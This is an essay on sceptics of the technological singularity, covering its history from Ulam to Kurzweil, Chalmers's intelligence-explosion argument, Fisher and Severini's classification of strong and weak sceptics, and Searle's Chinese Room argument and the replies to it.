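# Strong and weak sceptics of the technological singularity: their arguments and their forecasts

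## What the singularity claim says, step by step

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which self-reinforcing technical progress, usually through machine intelligence, transforms human affairs beyond prediction. The word comes from mathematics and physics. According to the SF Encyclopedia, a singularity in those fields is a point where a graphed equation goes to infinity and stops giving useful results, as theory predicts at the centre of a black hole. In most versions of the claim, the main driver is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, define AGI as AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, though they admit the definition is loose.

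Many people doubt the claim, for reasons that have little in common. Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, sort the doubters into strong and weak sceptics. The idea they reject is older and much less unified than its single name suggests.

### How the idea arose

The earliest known use of "singularity" for the human future is a second-hand report in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), Stanislaw Ulam's memorial essay for his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He did not separate von Neumann's words from his own, date the conversation or propose a mechanism, and there is nothing about intelligent machines in the sentence. Fisher and Severini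 trace the idea further back, to the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the core of Good's reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines at a rising pace. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the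 first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He also held that human survival depended on building one early, and guessed that it would incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, connected Good's machine with von Neumann's term "singularity". In a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be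 surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

His confidence rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and partly on there being several ways to reach superhuman intelligence. It could arise in a computer, in a large network together with its users, in a person working through a very intimate computer interface, or in a biologically improved human. He also thought that nobody could stop it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. If he was wrong, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s because engineers could no longer automate increasingly complex design work. The world would then have very powerful machines, but nothing in them would ever have "woken up".

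The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most ambitious attempt to turn all this into a law, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, states that an evolutionary process uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress increases exponentially. He counts biological evolution and human technology as a single such process. He thinks people miss the acceleration because they project today's pace forward in a straight line. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he puts progress in the twenty-first century at 100 years on the straight-line view and on the order of 20,000 years on his own. The larger number can be reconstructed from his claim, in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every ten years. If each decade of the century is counted at the rate it reaches by its end,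 the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress at the starting rate.

In Fisher and Severini's summary, Kurzweil holds that each technology follows an S-curve, with growth that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. A new technology then takes over on a steeper curve, and together these curves form an exponential. Whether that combined curve is real is disputed, and Kurzweil has defended it at length. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity, which he pictures as a merger of human and machine intelligence, for 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

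### Three ideas under one name

At least three different claims are in play here, and they can come apart.

Accelerating change is the claim that technical progress speeds up and has done so for a very long time. The evidence for it is historical curves, such as Adams's for coal, and it does not strictly require artificial intelligence.

The intelligence explosion claim describes a mechanism and doesn't depend on a long historical trend. In principle, the explosion could begin after a century of slow technological progress if somebody built a machine that was better than people at building machines.

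The third claim is that our models of the future stop working once minds greater than ours drive events. The usual image for this limit is a horizon. Vinge wrote that science-fiction authors already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now ended in the unknowable. This claim does not obviously require rapid change, since a slow handover to minds we cannot follow might make the future just as hard to predict.

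Vinge himself insisted on some of these distinctions. He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. Kurzweil's account is even harder to reconcile with the idea of a horizon. He dates the singularity and then describes what comes after it, including intelligence that spreads out from Earth and saturates the universe, which he couldn't do if the singularity hid everything beyond it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this complaint in 2007, and it seems right. It also matters for judging the sceptics, since an objection may refute one of the three claims without refuting the other two. If chip speeds levelled off, for example, that would weaken the case for Kurzweil's curve much more than the case for Good's mechanism.

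Chalmers also describes, but sets aside, a version in which quantities go to infinity. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines of human level take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit within that time. This "speed explosion" is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, because a mind can be fast without being intelligent, but the two can combine. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level in the same four years. Chalmers acknowledges that physical limits rule out infinite speed and intelligence, but replies that human brains are probably nowhere near those limits,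 so a process that stopped there could still go far beyond us. Muehlhauser (2012) likewise says that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he calls "the singularity", and his use of that term causes some confusion. His version is the most careful statement of the case, and he wrote it partly to show opponents exactly what they have to deny.

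He starts with three grades of machine. "AI", in his restricted sense, is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, so roughly AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. For the purposes of the argument only behaviour counts towards intelligence; whether anything goes on inside the machine is a question he postpones. The premises are these:

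1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Every line, the conclusion included, carries the rider "absent defeaters".

Chalmers deliberately set generous time limits, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. In 2010, he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half. He distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought the bottleneck was software.

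Chalmers gave two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, a system of parts that obey laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. Such a simulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too, and faster. Neither argument specifies a method. Chalmers doubted that anyone would create AI by writing the program by hand, but he left open the possibility of using machine learning.

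The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Brain emulation isn't either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain itself. But programs and learning algorithms have nearly always had room for improvement, so if one of these produces AI, a better version should produce AI+. If emulation produces AI first, Chalmers expects it to help researchers find an extendible method.

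The last step, from AI+ to AI++, is Good's reasoning in the form of a mathematical induction. Let AI₀ be the creator of the first AI+, and AI₁ that first AI+. Since AI₁ is more intelligent than its creator, it can design a better machine than its creator could, so it can produce an AI₂ that exceeds it by a similar margin, and the same reasoning applies to each later generation. The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation multiplies intelligence by a factor δ, n generations multiply it by δⁿ, and a hundredfold gain takes log 100 / log δ generations. With δ at 1.1, a 10% gain each time, that is 49 generations. To argue that AI++ will come "soon after" AI+, Chalmers adds that these machines will run on much faster hardware than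 ours.

This argument assumes that intelligence is one measurable thing. For any measure on which the induction works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails, so the measure has to match reasonably well what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent". Chalmers therefore gives a second version that doesn't rely on intelligence. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, since better programmers can create still better ones. That capacity must also correlate with something people care about, such as the ability to do science. If both conditions hold, scientific ability explodes along with programming skill.

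The conclusion is conditional on there being no defeaters. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might lose the wish to build such machines, or might forbid them, and an AI+ might decide that creating a successor was against its interests. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle to an explosion. If machines turned out to be incapable of improving on themselves, that would make a premise false rather than count as a defeater.

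### Where a doubter can stop the argument

Fisher and Severini find three questions underneath the disputes about transformative AI, and each of them catches on a different part of this argument.

One question is whether a non-biological intelligence is possible at all, which bears on the premise that there will be AI. A doubter can say that the brain is more than a machine, that nobody will ever manage to emulate it, or that a perfect emulation would still not be intelligent. Chalmers names philosophers and scientists who have taken each of these positions. He counts only behaviour in order to answer the last of them, at least as far as effects on the world are concerned.

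Other objections concern the trajectory, meaning how fast improvement compounds and for how long. They target the proportionality thesis and Kurzweil's cascade of curves. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, halving each time. The total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations run. Whether the same process produces a superintelligence or a modest improvement therefore depends on how much of each gain carries over to the next generation, a rate no one had measured when Chalmers wrote.

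The remaining question is how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, which affects the phrases "before long" and "soon after" and every date in the story. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine Good expected. In 1996, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. Chalmers concedes that the history of AI is a long series of optimistic predictions and disappointments, and that these failures should change what we believe "in significant ways". He responded by stretching the time scale from decades to centuries. A doubter may reply that this only makes the forecast harder to check. Such a doubter can deny that anyone knows enough to say when the reasoning about machines and their successors will apply, without disputing the reasoning itself.

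## Strong and weak sceptics: the definitions and the hard cases

In 2025, the political scientists Fisher and Severini published a classification with two camps in *Oxford Intersections: AI in Society*. Transformationalists largely take for granted that developers could soon build AGI and that it would alter society as we know it. Sceptics don't believe that AI can or will live up to these expectations, and Fisher and Severini find little else that sceptics have in common. The classification leaves aside whether the change would be good or bad, so somebody who expects AI to cure every disease and somebody who expects it to kill everyone are both transformationalists.

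Each camp has a strong and a weak variety, depending on its "tolerance for epistemic risk", or roughly how far its members will go beyond the evidence. A strong transformationalist thinks the transformation is inevitable. Vinge and Kurzweil are the main examples, and Fisher and Severini add two heads of AI businesses, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. A weak transformationalist thinks the transformation is only likely. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said a "posthuman" future depended on present technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both conditions would probably hold, but that neither was guaranteed.

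Weak sceptics are "similarly interested in predicting long-term technological change", but disagree with the transformationalists about how fast it happens or which models to use to predict it. Strong sceptics think such long-range forecasts "cannot be meaningfully made", or at least deserve less priority than short- and medium-term ones, because current AI development faces serious roadblocks.

On this scale, a strong sceptic is someone who refuses to speculate about the singularity, not someone who is very sure that it won't happen, as the term would mean in ordinary speech. Strong transformationalists accept the most speculation, followed by weak transformationalists, weak sceptics and strong sceptics. A weak sceptic is willing to fit a curve to a century of data and extend it by another fifty years. The forecaster Theodore Modis, Fisher and Severini's model of a weak sceptic, counts as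 weak because he makes forecasts, even though he published a chapter in 2012 called "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen".

### How philosophical is the dispute?

The classification supports a broader thesis that the argument over AI's future is fundamentally a philosophical disagreement about the history and future of technological change, and much less a disagreement about the technology itself. Fisher and Severini say that anyone who takes a position has to answer, openly or by assumption, the three questions already described, about non-biological intelligence, the trajectory of growth and how far ahead anyone can forecast. They add that science cannot prove the answers. The question about intelligence also covers whether we could know that we had built a non-biological intelligence.

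A transformationalist needs a favourable answer to all three questions, so a sceptic need only reject one. If each favourable answer had an 80% chance and the three were independent, the chance of getting all three would be only 51%. Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument, though not an impossible one, especially in the weaker version.

They say that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must hold that technology will continue to progress exponentially. This requirement is somewhat stronger than it needs to be, because AGI is a level of ability, and steady linear progress would also reach a fixed level, just later. Exponential growth matters a great deal for Kurzweil's dates, but much less for the claim that AGI will arrive and change everything.

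Their evidence that the dispute is not technical is mixed. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher who left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI, as saying that temperament divides the optimists from the pessimists and that he is "mildly depressed". He may well be right, but he was talking about whether AI will be good or bad for us, which is the question they had set aside.

Fisher and Severini's argument about surveys is better. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on polls of experts instead. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of those asked replied to the more recent polling, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. People who answer a survey about when AGI will arrive probably already think AGI is worth considering. If singularitarian ideas had shaped their answers,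 Bostrom was indirectly relying on the reasoning he had rejected. This is a reasonable worry, although nobody has shown how many of the respondents held such ideas.

The thesis goes too far where facts could settle part of the matter. Fisher and Severini themselves use economists' measurements of research productivity to argue about growth, and they check one of Modis's curves against later figures and find that it did not match them. In his 2012 reply to commentators on his singularity paper, Chalmers wrote that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligent designers produce correspondingly more intelligent machines. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. Whether a designer who is 10% better builds a machine that is 10% better is a factual question about designers and machines.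 Nobody had a good answer in 2012, so people relied on their general picture of history, and to that extent the broader thesis is right. But measurements could still bear on the question.

### Doubts about minds and doubts about forecasts

The definition of a strong sceptic is entirely about forecasting, but Fisher and Severini count the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn among the oldest strong sceptics for a different reason. According to the paper, Searle and McGinn would argue that intelligence emerges only from biological evolution, so something in the biological process probably makes non-biological intelligence impossible. The other strong sceptics, the philosopher Margaret Boden, who wrote a short introduction to AI, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, have doubts about forecasting. Boden distrusts long-range thinking about technology in general, and Acemoglu would not estimate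 AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

The two claims, one about what machines can be and the other about what forecasters can know, do not imply each other. An engineer might be certain that no computer will ever understand a word, yet extrapolate from present performance that computers will do most paid work by 2060. Her colleague might see no obstacle in principle to a thinking machine, but refuse to guess whether anybody will build one in the next thousand years.

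Fisher and Severini offer a link between the two. On their account, the philosophers argued that "intelligence" and "consciousness" were so poorly understood that any attempt to construct them from scratch would fail, and that this also made extrapolation unsound. It is hard to predict the arrival of something nobody can define, but this objection only works against forecasts of minds. Chalmers's argument depends only on how machines behave, which one can forecast without a theory of consciousness.

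The two claims also differ in epistemic risk. Refusing to forecast is cautious, while the claim that no computer program could ever be enough for a mind is riskier, because it covers every program that anyone will ever write and rests on philosophical argument. It may still be correct. In tolerance for epistemic risk, though, a strong sceptic about minds looks rather like a strong transformationalist.

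Even if intelligence has to be biological, that rules out only one route to a singularity. People could still use machines to enhance their own brains, one of the routes Vinge listed in 1993. Fisher and Severini accept this but cite Bostrom's reply that enhancement has much lower limits, since transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons.

Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI, introduced in 1980, is unrelated to the distinction between strong and weak sceptics, though the similar names can cause confusion. Strong AI is the thesis that running the right program is enough to give a computer a mind. Weak AI is the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle rejected strong AI but accepted weak AI, and a strong sceptic can do the same without contradiction. Many people also use "strong AI" to mean AGI, but in Searle's sense strong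 AI could be false even if a machine matched people at every task they perform. A transformationalist can agree with him about that and still think that mindless machines will transform the world.

### Seven sceptics, three questions

Useful labels should tell us what a person thinks about machine intelligence, forecasting and the singularity. We test this on seven people in the table, with Fisher and Severini's grade after each name except the last two, David Thorstad and Yann LeCun, whom they do not place. Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that the intelligence explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth. LeCun, a computer scientist, thinks that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence but that machines of some other design eventually will.

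| Sceptic | Is machine intelligence possible? | Can we forecast far ahead? | Is a singularity expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle (strong) | Yes for a machine with the causal powers of a brain; running a program is not enough | Not what his argument is about | No |
| McGinn (strong) | Doubts machine understanding; his main claim is about explaining consciousness | Not what his argument is about | In 1999, treated machines replacing us as a possible future |
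| Boden (strong) | Many obstacles, which is short of impossible | No | No |
| Modis (weak) | Not what his argument is about | Yes, with S-curves | No; growth levels off |
| Acemoglu (strong) | Doubts that learning from people will take AI beyond them | Not beyond about ten years | Makes no long-range forecast; expects small effects within ten years |
| Thorstad (not placed) | Does not rest his case on denying it | Attacks the growth assumptions in singularity forecasts | No |
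| LeCun (not placed) | Yes, though not with language models alone | Roughly | No sudden event; gradual progress |

Four people in the table have the label "strong", but none of them clearly holds both claims that the label covers. Searle and McGinn argue about minds, while Boden and Acemoglu argue about what we can predict. So you can't tell from the label alone which of these arguments you would have to answer.

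Searle is an easy case once we separate the question of whether machines will be conscious from the question of how they will affect the world. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) lists him among prominent theorists who think AI consciousness is far off, if it is possible at all. It also mentions a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, of whom 25% expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% by 2100. Searle disagrees with those researchers about consciousness, but that disagreement tells us little about how much machines will change the economy or the balance of power.

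McGinn fits his label less well. In the paper that Fisher and Severini cite, McGinn (1989) examines attempts to name a natural property of the brain that would explain consciousness. In *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary that McGinn checked in June 2026, Kuhn reports that McGinn attributes the difficulty to human understanding and thinks consciousness requires no intelligence. This thesis has little bearing on machine intelligence.

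McGinn wrote directly about the singularity's advocates in *Hello, HAL* (1999), his *New York Times* review of books by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Neil Gershenfeld. He called Moravec's picture of machines gradually displacing humanity "a heady and unnerving glimpse into a possible future", and was harshest about Moravec's writing on consciousness. Tech Monitor reports that he criticised all three books for relying on the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation, and for assuming that we can build a conscious machine while we know so little about how brains produce consciousness. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, complained that McGinn found Searle's best-known argument against machine understanding "devastating". Fisher and Severini therefore have some reason to group McGinn with Searle. But McGinn is an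 odd example of a strong sceptic about the singularity, because he grants that machines might replace us.

Acemoglu is the hardest of the seven to classify, because he is a strong sceptic about forecasting who has published a forecast. Fisher and Severini can answer that their definition only concerns the long term, and that he deliberately stopped at ten years and expressed doubt about anything further. But that answer depends on how long the long term is. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate, made in 2024, runs to 2034, so if human-level AI would show up in productivity, his low estimate contradicts Kurzweil's date. Acemoglu is therefore a weak sceptic about 2029, with a rival forecast from a different model, and a strong sceptic about the singularity that Kurzweil expects in 2045.

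Fisher and Severini also say that, given Acemoglu's doubts about long-range forecasting, it "comes as no surprise" that his estimates fell far below even those of the weak sceptics. This doesn't follow, because being unable to say what will happen after 2034 is no reason to expect little before then. A forecaster who really doesn't know should presumably allow for large effects as well as small ones. Acemoglu's low estimates must rest on other grounds. One that Fisher and Severini quote is that AI systems often learn from records of human behaviour, and that learning from people will not produce better-than-human performance. They think this is close to Searle and Boden's criticism, but it differs importantly from Searle's, which would apply equally to a program that outperformed everybody. Elsewhere they treat Acemoglu as typical of those who expect growth to alternately speed up and slow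 down but stay roughly steady overall, although this is the kind of long-range expectation he had declined to have.

LeCun's case shows a different weakness in the scheme. Weak sceptics and weak transformationalists differ only in degree, since both accept long-range forecasting and deal in likelihoods, and the line between them depends on what counts as "soon". LeCun thinks that machines will surpass us, but people call him a sceptic because he disputes the method and the timetable. Chalmers, who in 2010 put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, falls on the transformationalist side, but somebody with the same model of the world who said 40% would presumably be a sceptic. Fisher and Severini call their contrasts "stylized" and warn that sceptics reached their views separately and form no organised camp. Even with these caveats, it would be unwise to use the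 scheme to count how many people are on each side.

### Other ways of sorting the doubters

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers sorted the 26 articles in the symposium on his paper by their attitude to the singularity. About four were wholeheartedly in favour, meaning that they treated a singularity as likely, and another eleven or so leaned that way or at least discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical, and about seven expressed "wholehearted skepticism". He did not classify the remaining article, by the philosopher Richard Brown, which is mainly about consciousness. These counts cover one journal's contributors, so they are weak evidence of what philosophers or AI researchers in general believed.

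Chalmers grades authors by how firmly they reject the conclusion, which is closer to the everyday meaning of a strong or a mild sceptic. Authors with the same grade can have different reasons. The logician Selmer Bringsjord, one of the wholehearted seven, doubted machine intelligence. He argued that human minds belong to a more powerful class than any ordinary computer, so AI can never reach our level. The AI researcher Drew McDermott was just as wholehearted, but he argued that each improvement might be smaller than the last, so that the total approaches a limit. That is weak scepticism on Fisher and Severini's scale. Chalmers answered that his own argument stipulates a minimum size for every step, though he allowed that one can still question whether steps of that size will continue. Of the seven, only Bringsjord, McDermott and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky engaged with Chalmers's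 premises in detail.

It is odd to call the economist Robin Hanson even a mild sceptic, because he expects the same outcome as Chalmers by other means. Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be significant. He argued that IQ scores were already rising by three points a decade and culture was developing too, so intelligence would eventually reach any given level without special help. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person.

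The philosopher Daniel Dennett was also mild by this count. He complained, among other things, that it is a bad idea to talk much about the singularity when our dependence on the Internet matters more. McDermott said something similar about environmental catastrophe and nuclear war. This is close to the second half of Fisher and Severini's definition, on which long-range predictions "should not be prioritized", so Dennett could be a mild sceptic under one scheme and a strong one under the other. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if another is more important. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, it is worth having at least a hundred people think hard about it. That is a good answer to someone who is only ranking topics, but it won't persuade someone who denies that we can make long-range forecasts at all, because they will question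 the basis for the 1% figure.

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi draws a cruder, more humorous division between two rival churches. Singularitarians hold three dogmas: that an artificial superintelligence will probably appear in the foreseeable future, that it may well dominate humanity, and that our generation has a primary duty to prevent it or make it benign. AItheists believe that computers only manipulate symbols and cannot think, know or be conscious, so there is nothing to discuss. Floridi names Searle as an AItheist, and complains that Searle took him for a believer in true AI. The AItheists correspond to the strong sceptics about minds. Neither group includes Boden, who doubts the forecasts, or Modis, who makes more pessimistic ones, and Kurzweil is too optimistic to fit well among the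 Singularitarians.

Floridi thinks both churches are mistaken. He considers true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody has any idea how to begin engineering it. He borrows from every kind of sceptic. Like Modis, he points out that growth that looks exponential can turn out to be an S-curve, and he mocks experts' record of predictions, as a strong sceptic about forecasting might. Yet he also predicted, correctly, that no program would win the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018, and offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if one did.

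He still thinks digital technology is already changing how we live and understand ourselves, using machines "no cleverer than a toaster". Transformationalists and sceptics differ over what AGI would do to society, so he does not clearly fit either camp, because he expects the transformation to happen without AGI.

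## Searle's argument and what it leaves open

John Searle's case against strong AI began with a program that answered questions about stories. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote it in the 1970s, using "scripts", stored descriptions of what usually happens in settings such as restaurants. If a man in a story was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story didn't state this. Some AI researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story and explained how people understand stories. Searle set out to refute both claims in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

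Searle spent a good part of the next two decades correcting the many readers who thought he had argued that machines can't think.

### The Chinese Room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room, where he receives three batches of Chinese writing and English instructions for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another by shape alone. He follows the instructions and hands back more Chinese symbols. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the instructions a program and his symbols answers. In time, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and from outside the two sets of answers look equally good. In English he knows what the words mean, whereas in Chinese he is only following rules about shapes.

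Since Searle does everything that a computer running the program would do, he concludes that no computer understands Chinese merely by running it. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes precursors of the idea. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a set of written instructions that would let somebody produce chess moves without knowing the game. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian.

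Ten years after the original paper, Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, an article for *Scientific American*, restated the argument as a short proof:

1. Computer programs are formal. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols, and the rules take no account of what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Form alone neither constitutes content nor suffices for it.
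4. Therefore, running a program neither constitutes a mind nor suffices for one.

Searle uses the Chinese room to support the claim that form alone does not suffice for content. He also remarks that this claim is, at one level, true by definition. That seems to me too quick. We can define "syntax" as whatever lacks meaning of its own, but that definition doesn't settle whether a particular machine, as it runs, has states that mean something, so Searle still needs the thought experiment to settle it.

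Searle then adds the premise that brains cause minds. From this he infers that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. He compares this to an electric motor that drives a car as fast as a petrol engine, which must deliver at least as much power but can work in a completely different way. Combining this inference with his earlier conclusion, he argues that an artificial brain could not duplicate the brain's powers just by running a program, and that human brains do not produce minds just by running one either.

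### Does anything in the room understand?

Proponents of the best-known objection, the systems reply, accept that the man understands no Chinese. They argue that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do the calculations in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and still understand no Chinese. He added that if we credit a system with understanding because it uses a program to turn inputs into outputs, we must also credit the stomach, since we can describe digestion as information processing.

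Dennett thought Searle had missed the point. He and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had reprinted the 1980 paper with a critical commentary in their book *The Mind's I*, which Searle had reviewed harshly. In June 1982, The New York Review of Books printed Dennett's reply on behalf of them both. Searle had mocked the idea that a person plus some "bits of paper" could understand what the person couldn't. Dennett suggested imagining a person plus the Library of Congress and its staff, which is closer to the size of program the example needs and sounds much more like something with powers of its own. He also insisted that he, not his brain, understands English. Searle had found this as implausible as saying that he digests pizza but his digestive tract doesn't. Dennett suggested replacing "digest" with "enjoy", since nobody looks for the part of a person that enjoys pizza.

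Searle replied that the whole system, however large it grows, has no more means of attaching meanings to the symbols than the man has. He said he had never denied that a whole can have properties its parts lack.

I think this reply changes the argument. The room was supposed to prove that running a program could never be enough for understanding, but Searle is now asking his opponents to explain how it could be. His question is fair, but the lack of an explanation doesn't prove that it's impossible, and Searle admitted that science was also largely ignorant of how brains produce mental states. The memorising version doesn't prove it either, because it assumes that a person must understand whatever any system inside him understands, which the systems reply denies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by David Cole that pushes our intuitions the other way.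 Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that their joint activity produced somebody who understood English when none of them did.

None of this shows that the room understands Chinese. Searle's stomach example also has some force, because anyone who gives the reply needs a principled way to say which systems have minds. The obvious way is to point out that the Chinese system answers questions about hamburgers and the stomach doesn't, but that is a behavioural test, and Searle meant the Chinese room to make us doubt such tests.

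### Adding a body or a brain

In the robot reply, the computer is placed inside a robot with a camera and limbs, because its symbols may lack meaning for want of any causal link to the things they stand for, such as hamburgers. Searle first points out that this gives up strong AI as he defined it, since the robot's mind would depend on more than its program. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he still sees them all only as shapes.

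Searle is right about the concession, but an engineer who only wants to build a machine that understands loses little by making it. His other answer again depends on what the man inside knows. If the man's ignorance doesn't show that the room lacks understanding, it doesn't show that the robot lacks it either.

The brain-simulator reply supposes that a program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story. If we deny that the machine understands the story, it seems we must deny that she does. Searle found this an odd reply for a believer in strong AI to make, because the appeal of strong AI had been that we could learn how the mind works without studying the brain. He then replaced the computer with a man operating water pipes. The man follows instructions for opening and closing valves, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come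 out at the end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that it is absurd to think that the two together do. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states.

Here the argument depends entirely on causal powers, which Dennett challenged in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He agreed that a program on paper has none, but argued that a running program has many. It can control an oil refinery, for example, and that is real control rather than a simulation. Dennett reported that Searle had admitted in conversation that a chip could, in principle, duplicate all the brain's powers of control, so that it could run a human body in everything the body does, including talking about its feelings. Any remaining causal powers would then make no difference to behaviour, although if they are physical,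 outsiders should in principle be able to detect them.

Searle saw no mystery in how the brain causes conscious states such as thirst. He held that thirst is a feature of the brain in the way that liquidity is a feature of water, which molecules cause without producing a separate substance. He also thought that two systems could behave alike when only one of them had a mind, just as a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed. The comparison shows that the same effects can have different inner causes. But an engineer can say what makes a locomotive a steam engine, whereas Searle couldn't say what makes a system conscious and thought that neurobiology would have to find out.

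Searle also thought Dennett had a deeper reason for disagreeing. As Searle read him, Dennett rejected the premise that minds have contents, because he held that we merely adopt a "stance" when we credit somebody with beliefs. If nobody's thoughts have meaning in Searle's literal sense, then lacking such meaning doesn't make a computer different from us.

### "I Married a Computer"

Searle applied the argument to a singularity theorist in April 1999, when he reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books under the title "I Married a Computer". Kurzweil used "spiritual" to mean conscious. He predicted that within a few decades people would copy their minds onto better hardware and go on living as software, with backup copies in case of accidents. To support his forecasts, he pointed out that he had predicted to within a year when a computer would beat the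 world chess champion.

Searle explained how Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, chose its moves. It followed the possible moves and countermoves to a depth of twelve levels, and in some positions as far as forty. A scoring function, which IBM said used about 8,000 factors, gave each final position a number. The machine then worked backwards, scoring earlier positions from later ones, and chose the move that led to the highest number. It examined 200 million positions a second. In Searle's illustration, each side always has eight moves to choose from, which gives 8¹², or about 69 billion, positions at the twelfth level. The machine could examine that many in just under six minutes. Searle thought a good human player might consider a few hundred.

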